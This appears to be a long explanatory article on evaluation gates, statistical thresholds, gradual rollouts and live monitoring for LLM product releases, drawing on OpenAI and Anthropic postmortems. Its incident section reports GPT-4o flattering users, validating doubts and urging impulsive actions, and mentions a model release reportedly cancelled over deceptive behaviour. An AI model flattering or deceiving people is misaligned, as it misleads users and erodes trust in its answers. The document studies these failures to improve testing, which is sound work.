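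Zhang and colleagues therefore require the candidate to pass the non-inferiority test on every subgroup. The team doesn't need to adjust for the number of tests, because it can release a harmful version only if the harmed subgroup passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. If the team instead tested each subgroup for significant harm, the usual correction for multiple tests would make each alarm harder to trigger, and harm would be easier to miss.

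They simulated this with 512 cases per subgroup and one subgroup just beyond its permitted drop. A team looking for significant harm released the bad version 93% of the time with one subgroup and 99.7% with 32. A team using an exact non-inferiority test released it less than 3% of the time in both cases. The damaged subgroup exceeded its limit by only a tenth of the permitted drop, which any test would struggle to detect, so the 99.7% is less alarming than it looks.

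Small subgroups make this rule hard to satisfy. With 40 cases, the retailer's margin of error would be about ±10 points for two equally good versions, so a candidate would have to score about five points higher than the baseline to rule out a 5-point drop. The team could write more cases about opened items and allow a larger drop in groups that matter less. It should also have the specialist read the newly failing answers in any group whose score drops sharply.

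Some failures are too serious to allow any margin. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), every case about safety, authority or when to decline must pass in all of its three to five runs. Ordinary quality cases need only reach a threshold such as 95%, and the team reports each scenario separately. Under the safety rule, the retailer would reject a candidate that told one customer to post a swollen battery, even if its average score had risen.

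A zero-tolerance rule needs a very reliable grader. The retailer's judge wrongly fails one good answer in ten, so even if the assistant answered all 20 battery cases correctly, the judge would have only a 12% chance of passing them all. Code should grade these cases where it can, and otherwise a person should confirm each failure before it blocks a release.

Cost and delay need their own limits, because combining them with quality in one score lets low cost make up for bad answers. *LLM Readiness Harness*, another paper by Maiorano, calculates a weighted "readiness" score. With its "risk-first" weights, GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.664 on one sample of questions when it retrieved ten passages and 0.741 when it retrieved three. With three passages, it found the right evidence less often (78% against 90%), its answers were slightly less faithful to that evidence, and it responded more slowly, but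 it scored higher because it cost less. However, Maiorano's system treats policy violations as an automatic failure whatever the score, and Dropbox keeps its yes-or-no requirements separate from its numeric limits.

### Maiorano's quality gate over 38 runs

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, the study with the slowing marketing assistant, is a rare published record of a gate's decisions over time. The assistant combined eight specialised agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only company staff used it. For four weeks, each merge into the main code started an evaluation with five measures:

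| Measure | Needed to promote | Rollback line | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with a useful response | At least 80% | 56% | 91.5–100% |
| Context kept across research questions | At least 90% | 63% | 100% |
| 95th-percentile response time | Under 15 seconds | Not specified | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 66.5% | 96–100% |
| Answers citing evidence where needed | At least 80% | 56% | 50–100% |

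The gate returned "promote" if a version met all five thresholds. It returned "rollback" if any measure fell below 70% of its threshold, and "hold" for a smaller miss, which the engineers would investigate.

Maiorano based the thresholds on earlier trials. The assistant had completed 92% to 95% of tasks, so the 80% threshold left room for harder cases. Staff had tended to give up on answers that took more than 15 seconds. These limits are generous. A version could complete 12% fewer tasks and still be promoted, and one that failed 30% of its safety tests would get a "hold" rather than a "rollback".

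Of the 38 runs, 36 ended in "promote", two in "rollback" and none in "hold". The rollbacks were the first two runs, in which the assistant completed all of its tasks but cited evidence in only half of the answers that needed it.

Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with simpler gates. Without the evidence measure, both bad versions would have passed. They would also have passed a gate that checked only task success and response time, and one that relied on ordinary software tests. Dropping the safety measure didn't change any decisions. Maiorano didn't remove the other three measures one at a time, but doing so wouldn't have changed any decisions either, since no version missed those thresholds in the run records.

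Two runs with the same fault are weak evidence for Maiorano's conclusion that evidence coverage is the main sign of a severe regression. The study's evidence that these versions were severely bad is the same low citation score that made the gate reject them. They were also the first versions tested, so there are no earlier results to show that anything had got worse. The assistant had no customers yet, so the absence of later rollbacks is weak evidence of how releases would affect them.

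Maiorano also had two people and a judge grade 60 answers without seeing the automatic verdicts. The sample contained 40 answers that the gate's checks had accepted and 20 that they had rejected. The evaluators' counts below follow from the agreement figures in the paper:

| Grader | Rejected, of the 40 accepted | Rejected, of the 20 rejected | Kappa with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | 6 | 6 | 0.17 |
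| Second evaluator | 4 | 2 | 0.00 |
| Judge | 9 | 7 | 0.13 |

The second evaluator rejected a tenth of the answers the gate had passed and a tenth of those it had rejected, so the gate's verdict did not predict that evaluator's opinion. The gate made 16 of its 20 rejections because the response was slow, which isn't visible in the text.

Speed can't explain why the judge rejected nine answers that the gate had accepted. Those answers were cut off, were generic, were in the wrong language or contained invented product features. Some of the nine may have been false alarms, since the two human reviewers rejected fewer, and their agreement with each other was only fair (kappa 0.36). Even if only four of the 40 answers were faulty, the gate's average task success rate of 97.9% would be too high. The kappas measure agreement on single answers, so they don't directly show that any release decision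 was wrong.

The study shows only that, on one system, a gate with a citation check stopped two versions with an obvious citation fault that ordinary tests would have missed. One author designed, ran and assessed the gate. Because the record contains no holds and no subtle regressions, it can't show how often such a gate misses a bad release or blocks a good one.

### Testing the gate with deliberate faults

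A team doesn't have to wait for real regressions to learn whether its gate works. It can break the application on purpose and see whether the gate stops it. *LLM Readiness Harness* did this with a system that used GPT-4.1 to send support tickets to the right department. One faulty prompt shifted the way the model routed tickets, and another removed key safety instructions. The gate ran each on about 60 tickets from each of two collections:

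| Tickets | Fault | Policy pass rate | Correct routing | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Shifted routing | 96.7% → 88.3% | 28.3% → 35.0% | Fail |
| Customer support | No safety instructions | 96.7% → 0% | 28.3% → 35.0% | Fail |
| IT support | Shifted routing | 93.3% → 91.5% | 38.3% → 37.3% | Fail |
| IT support | No safety instructions | 93.3% → 0% | 38.3% → 40.0% | Fail |

Routing accuracy rose in three of the four tests, so a gate that checked only accuracy would have released those versions. This is good evidence for a separate policy check.

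Maiorano's result is weaker evidence that the gate can tell good versions from bad ones. Removing the safety instructions made every ticket fail, which any policy check would catch. The routing fault on IT tickets lowered the policy score by less than two points, about one ticket in 60, and the score could easily vary that much between runs of an unchanged prompt. Maiorano doesn't report running an unchanged version through the gate, so a gate that rejected everything would have had the same perfect record.

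In the full results, Maiorano also compares an original prompt with an ordinary revision. The revision's policy pass rate was 89.0% on customer support tickets, down from 97.3%, and 87.5% on IT tickets, down from 95.7%. The drop on customer support tickets is as large as the one from the deliberate routing fault. The paper doesn't put the revised prompt through the gate, which would have been a more realistic test of whether the gate could stop an unplanned bad edit.

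A retailer's test of its gate might include these versions:

- the baseline, unchanged, 20 times
- a prompt without the line about opened headphones
- a policy page that says 60 days instead of 30
- a retrieval step that returns the laptop section for every question about gifts.

Small faults make the most useful tests, because the team already expects the gate to catch total failures. The unchanged runs measure false alarms, but even if 20 of them all pass, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 14%.

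The gate can catch a fault only if some test case triggers it. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) tested gates on incorrect repairs that language models had made to code after a dependency changed. With typical inputs, a gate that used every available check still released 41% of these repairs. The choice of inputs mattered more than the kind of check, and a separate model could suggest useful unusual inputs from the dependency's release notes. The retailer could use a policy announcement in the same way.

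The gate's own code needs testing too. Maiorano's published pseudocode treats a higher number as better for every measure, so if implemented as written, it would roll back any version with a 95th-percentile response time under 10.5 seconds. The run records show that the real gate didn't do this, but testing the gate on one fast, correct version would catch the mistake.

### Who decides on a held release

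A hold means the evidence doesn't settle whether to release the change, so a person has to decide. At the retailer, that should be the returns manager, who is responsible for what customers are told, not the developer who wants to finish the change. In Langfuse, a company can allow only project administrators and owners to move the "production" label to a new prompt. If nobody decides, the baseline stays in place.

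Keeping the baseline can be risky, because it may contain the fault that the candidate fixes, or the provider may be about to retire its model. The manager then has to compare two risky options, and the gate's margin may no longer be appropriate.

Before the manager decides on the shorter answers, the specialist should read the eight newly passing cases as well as the 12 newly failing ones, because the judge may have been just as wrong about those. The manager can then ask for the larger test, send the edit back or override the hold. If she overrides it, the record might look like this:

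```
CHANGE      shorter answers, prompt version 42
GATE        HOLD: change -2.0 points, interval -6.4 to +2.4, margin 5
DECISION    release to 10% of customers for one week
DECIDED BY  returns manager
REASON      9 of the 12 newly failing answers were correct but brief
WATCH       complaints about opened items; undo after 3 confirmed errors
REVIEW      one week after release
```

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* notes that companies in regulated fields need to document how they evaluated each model update and why they accepted it or rolled it back. These records are also useful outside regulated fields. If nearly all the releases that the retailer's manager approves over the gate's objection turn out well, the gate is probably too strict. If several cause complaints, the manager is overriding it too easily.

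A developer whose edit is sent back can resubmit it until a version passes by luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that each slightly exceeded the permitted drop. Testing them all on the same cases and releasing any that passed led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time. Dividing the 5% error allowance among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%. In their procedure, a failed test ends the attempt, and a repaired version needs new cases or a retesting plan written beforehand.

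### When developers stop trusting the gate

Suppose the retailer's developers open 60 pull requests a month and three contain a regression. A gate that catches 80% of regressions and wrongly blocks 15% of harmless changes will block about 11 pull requests, of which only two or three contain a regression. Developers will soon ask for overrides without reading the failures. If the gate wrongly blocked only 2% of harmless changes, about two thirds of the pull requests it blocked would contain a regression.

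The team can't remove the randomness, so it has to restrict what can block a change. Langfuse recommends blocking on code checks with clear criteria and treating a new judge's scores as warnings. Once the baseline score has held steady and the false alarms have stopped, the team can let that score block a merge. If a metric later becomes unreliable, the team should turn it back into a warning and record who made the change.

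Developers also need to know what to fix. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build LLM products and found that teams often collected evaluation data but couldn't tell whether the prompt, the retrieval step or the model had caused a failure. The retailer's developers would have the same problem if the gate reported only "76%, hold", so the gate's report should link each changed case to its trace.

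### How many teams block releases on evaluation results

No survey from 2025 or 2026 reliably shows whether a bad evaluation result stops a release, mainly because the surveys cover related but different questions. LangChain, for example, asked teams which kinds of evaluation they use.

Interviews by van der Maden and colleagues in early 2025 suggest that formal gates were rare. Twelve of the 19 participants began with informal "vibe checks", and three used judges. Eleven had tried to turn their checks into a repeatable system, but most said they hadn't got as far as they wanted. The researchers also cite a Microsoft study with 332 survey responses, in which only 36.3% of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms. Nineteen interviews are too few to estimate a percentage for the industry, and practice has probably changed since then.

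Two surveys from the summer of 2026 asked companies whether an automated evaluation alone could approve an AI agent's change to a live system. One, VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), covers 157 organisations with at least 100 employees. In that June survey, 34% already allowed such approval for low-risk agents and 22% ruled it out for the foreseeable future. Only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation, and 8% ran no evaluations before release.

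Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that by August, 27% of a separate sample of 140 allowed such changes and 35% ruled them out. Respondents in both surveys chose to take part, so the difference may not reflect a change across the industry. The figures also don't measure how many companies use release gates. A company that requires human approval may still block every release that fails its tests, and one that allows automatic approval for a few low-risk agents may have no gate on its other products.

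In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations evaluated before release said that at least one agent or LLM feature had passed the tests and then failed a customer within the past year.

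## Releases that passed their tests and were worse

Companies rarely explain in public how a bad version got past their tests, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of three episodes, involving ChatGPT, Claude and the coding agent Claude Code. The accounts give dates, causes and which checks missed the problem, though the companies are describing their own mistakes and may leave things out.

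### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

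The update did well on offline evaluations, which use stored prompts instead of live users, and in an A/B test, which compares the results of giving different versions to separate groups of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily.

Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them. Its other test results were good, so the testers' impressions were the only evidence against the update, and OpenAI released it. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager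 to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

Users complained right away. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI also found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

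OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over a behaviour problem even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. In September 2026 it reportedly cancelled a release for a similar reason. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model hadn't met safety standards.

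### Three faults in the software that runs Claude

In August and September 2025, some of Claude's answers got worse although Anthropic hadn't changed the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to three overlapping faults:

| Fault | Effect | Extent | Introduced | Fixed or rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | August 5 | September 4 |
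| Server misconfiguration | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Some requests to three models | August 25 | September 2 |
| Compiler bug | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Haiku 3.5, possibly two other models | August 25 or 26 | September 4 to 12 |

Anthropic normally checked such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and deployed them to a small "canary" group first. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

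Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation until late in the month. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers and complaints rose sharply, but nobody immediately connected the two. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same kind of server, so some people had consistently bad sessions while others saw nothing wrong. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

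An earlier workaround had hidden the compiler bug. Engineers added it in December 2024 for a related problem and removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed the deeper fault in the compiler.

Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably distinguished working software from broken software. It also added a check for unexpected characters and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

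### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes from March and April 2026. On March 4, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking could make the screen appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had produced slightly less intelligent work and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

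On March 26, Anthropic changed how sessions resumed after more than an hour idle. The software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so Claude gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

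The third change was much like the retailer's edit. On April 16, Anthropic told Claude Code to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. While investigating complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits on April 20. The company doesn't say how large that evaluation was or how many others showed no drop. With enough evaluations, one could fall by 3% by chance, although a drop on both models makes that less likely.

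Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as customers. It will also roll out changes that might make Claude less intelligent gradually, with "soak periods" in which it monitors a change before going further.

### Why the tests missed them

| Change | Days until fix or rollback | Main reason it got through |
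|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 4 | No test for sycophancy, and good scores outweighed testers' doubts |
| Claude routing error | 30 | Few requests affected at first, and no continuous tests on the live system |
| Claude server misconfiguration | 8 | No check for stray characters |
| Claude compiler bug | 10 to 18 | Appeared only under certain server conditions |
| Claude Code reasoning effort | 34 | Tests showed the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind |
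| Claude Code deleted reasoning | 15 | Appeared only after an hour's inactivity |
| Claude Code length limit | 4 | Small effect that the original evaluations didn't show |

OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, and OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged flattery. A team can find gaps like this by listing its written rules and marking those without test cases. The returns manager might find that none of the 200 cases checks the assistant's instruction not to press customers to accept store credit.

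OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, which no list of rules would have led anyone to test for. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal habits because users had complained that it was overfamiliar, and counted goblins because a safety researcher had happened to notice a few.

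Testing is also likely to miss faults that develop over a long session, because a good pipeline starts each case in a fresh environment. Idle sessions are ordinary for some users, though Anthropic called them a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), Willison counts 11 such sessions open at once and estimates spending more time in them than in new ones. Code could have caught this bug without a judge by moving the clock forward an hour, sending several messages and checking that the software deleted the old reasoning only once. The retailer needs a similar test for a customer who asks about headphones in the evening and writes "so can I bring them in?" the next morning.

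The compiler bug would have been much harder to catch before release. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on what other operations the server was running and whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's original evaluations may have missed the harm from the length limit because they had too few cases or because they covered the wrong kinds of task. Anthropic doesn't say which. Reliably detecting a three-point drop takes about 870 paired cases if one verdict in ten changes. A small team could afford Anthropic's method of removing prompt lines one at a time. If the retailer's prompt has 20 lines, testing it without each one would cost about $104 at the earlier prices, although 140 cases would reveal only large effects. The method can also miss lines that do harm only in combination. Anthropic says the length limit hurt quality in combination with other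 prompt changes, and OpenAI's changes had each looked good separately.

Staff can miss faults because their version of the product differs from the customers'. Testing the customers' version helps, but when Anthropic's engineers did so, an unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning hid the deletion bug in most sessions.

OpenAI had a similar experience with Codex, its coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation for which OpenAI moved all its staff to the same set-up as customers. The investigation still missed a fault that had shipped on October 1. According to Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the fault was discovered in January 2026, when Fitch, an outside developer, reported it and its cause. A security measure in the released version had changed the settings available to the commands that Codex ran. The fault appeared only on computers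 set up in certain ways, and OpenAI's staff may not have had any such computers.

The testers' warning about GPT-4o raises the harder problem of how much weight to give a worry that no test has confirmed. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, argues that researchers and engineers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut feeling, and quotes Jeff Bezos: "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." That may be too strong, because people remember this warning for being correct, and companies don't publish how often testers' worries turn out to be unfounded. A sensible compromise is to hold the release long enough to turn the worry into a test. OpenAI's testers could have written 50 messages describing bad ideas and compared how often each version praised the ideas.

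A larger test suite wouldn't have prevented the mistake over reasoning effort. Anthropic's tests had shown that quality would fall slightly. More cases would have measured that drop more precisely, but the company still wouldn't have known that users would rather wait for better work.

### Gradual rollout

Some faults will pass any set of tests, so teams also roll out new versions gradually. They give each version to a small share of users, compare those users' results with everyone else's, and increase the share in steps.

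If the retailer gives its shorter answers to 10% of customers, those customers will receive about 500 answers a week. A five-point drop in quality would then mean 25 extra bad answers in the first week, instead of 250 if every customer got them. The team should assign versions by customer, so that nobody switches versions halfway through a conversation, and run both versions at the same time, as in the final comparison before release.

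Each step of a rollout has to last long enough for problems to appear. Claude Code's deletion bug had no effect until someone left a session idle for an hour. A customer wrongly told that she can return opened headphones may not find out until she takes them to the shop two weeks later. OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update to everyone within two days, so most users already had the flattering version while the company was studying the early feedback.

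Long waits are impractical for a team that makes many changes. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic shipped 3,000 changes, more than 200 a day. A team working at that pace can save long rollouts for changes that might affect answers, as Anthropic plans to do for Claude Code. It should also record which changes were active in each conversation.

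A rollout can't protect users from changes that happen after it ends. For example, Anthropic's routing error affected few requests until a traffic change more than three weeks later increased the number.

### Grading live conversations

After the rollout, the team has to keep checking real conversations, as Dropbox does by scoring a sample in the background. Code checks can run on every answer, so they are good at finding rare faults. Tibo reports that a bug that could make Codex switch languages mid-answer affected less than 0.25% of sessions. At a rate of 0.25%, a 200-case test would have a 39% chance of including even one example, which the team might dismiss as an oddity. The retailer's 5,000 live answers in a week would include about 12, and code can easily detect Korean letters in an English reply.

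Judging all 5,000 answers on three criteria would cost about $135 a week with GPT-6.2 Sol. During the 10% rollout, these judgments would measure the difference between the two versions to within about four points, provided the judge scores short and long answers by the same standard. The judge can still miss mistakes caused by the wrong policy section, so the specialist needs to keep reading a random sample.

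The team should break the results down by version, server type and customer type. OpenAI used this kind of breakdown to find out why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. Users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality received only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but those responses contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as everyone else's. This led OpenAI to a training reward that favoured goblin metaphors. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the habit carried over into that model.

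Monitoring can also cover what an agent does. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. A team could track this by counting how many files the agent reads before each edit, without needing a judge to assess the code's quality.

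Privacy limits how much of these conversations a person can read. The retailer can check them automatically with code and the judge model and keep only the verdicts, though this still uses personal data. When a customer reports a problem, the retailer can ask for permission to read the full conversation.

### User reports

Users detected the faults in all three episodes, but their reports are hard to interpret. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, points out that complaints about a model getting worse are often unfounded. A company that investigated every wave of complaints would waste a lot of time.

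Reports are more useful if the software attaches the version, server and session details to each one. Suppose the retailer normally gets 25 complaints a week, and a fault triples the complaint rate in a tenth of conversations. The total rises to about 30, which looks like an ordinary busy week. But complaints within the affected tenth rise from two or three to seven or eight, which is worth investigating. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI added these kinds of details to its feedback command. Engineers could then trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it, and they sorted through more than 100 issues a day.

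Most unhappy customers don't report anything, so the team should also track how customers behave. tianpan.co's *The User Adaptation Trap* (2026) suggests measuring how often people accept the first answer. For the retailer, warning signs include customers repeating a question or asking for a member of staff. The clearest sign would be a shop refusing a return that the assistant had approved.

### What A/B tests miss

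An A/B test shows which version did better on the company's metrics. For GPT-4o, those included users' ratings, their preferences between responses and how they used the product. A flattering model can do well on all of these. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

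The retailer could make the same mistake. Customers will probably be happier with an assistant that says yes to every return, at least until the shop refuses one. The retailer should therefore also count refused returns in its A/B test, wait for those results, and have specialists label a random sample of answers from each version.

Average results can also hide harm to a small group. Lambert points out that features such as memory give each ChatGPT user a slightly different product, and that no set of test users can cover all the combinations. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse for some people but had no evidence that it did so generally.

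Retention, the share of users who come back, had favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it helped the Codex team find a fault. The team's overall product figures showed no problem, so it modelled how retention varied with the software version, the time of day, the hardware and other factors. The model and evaluations run on each type of hardware pointed to slightly worse performance on some older machines, and OpenAI removed those machines.

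### Alerts and rollback

An alert is useful only if someone knows what to do when it arrives. The retailer might use these:

| Signal | What the team checks | Alert | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray characters, empty replies or broken links | Every answer | More than three in an hour | Undo the latest change |
| Judge's pass rate | 200 random answers a day | A fall of six points | Specialist reads 20 failures |
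| Requests for a member of staff | Every conversation | Double the usual rate in any group | Compare versions and servers |
| Refused returns that the assistant had approved | Every return | Three in a week | Returns manager reviews the release |

Stray characters almost never appear in a working system, so a few justify rolling back a change. The pass rate varies much more. With 200 answers a day, a six-point fall would happen by chance about once every seven weeks, so engineers should investigate before rolling back.

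A team can undo a bad prompt in minutes if it has kept the old one. OpenAI first changed its model's instructions to reduce the harm quickly, then restored a version of GPT-4o from late March. But an older version may also have faults. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

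The team should therefore rerun its tests on the restored version, including new cases based on the fault, and check that the rollback reached everyone. It also has to decide which parts to restore. If the retailer shortened its return window on the day it released the new prompt, it should bring back the old prompt but keep the new policy text. Otherwise the assistant would again promise customers 30 days when the shop now allows 21. A rollback also doesn't correct what the assistant has already told people. The retailer can use its saved traces to find customers who received wrong answers and decide whether to honour those answers.
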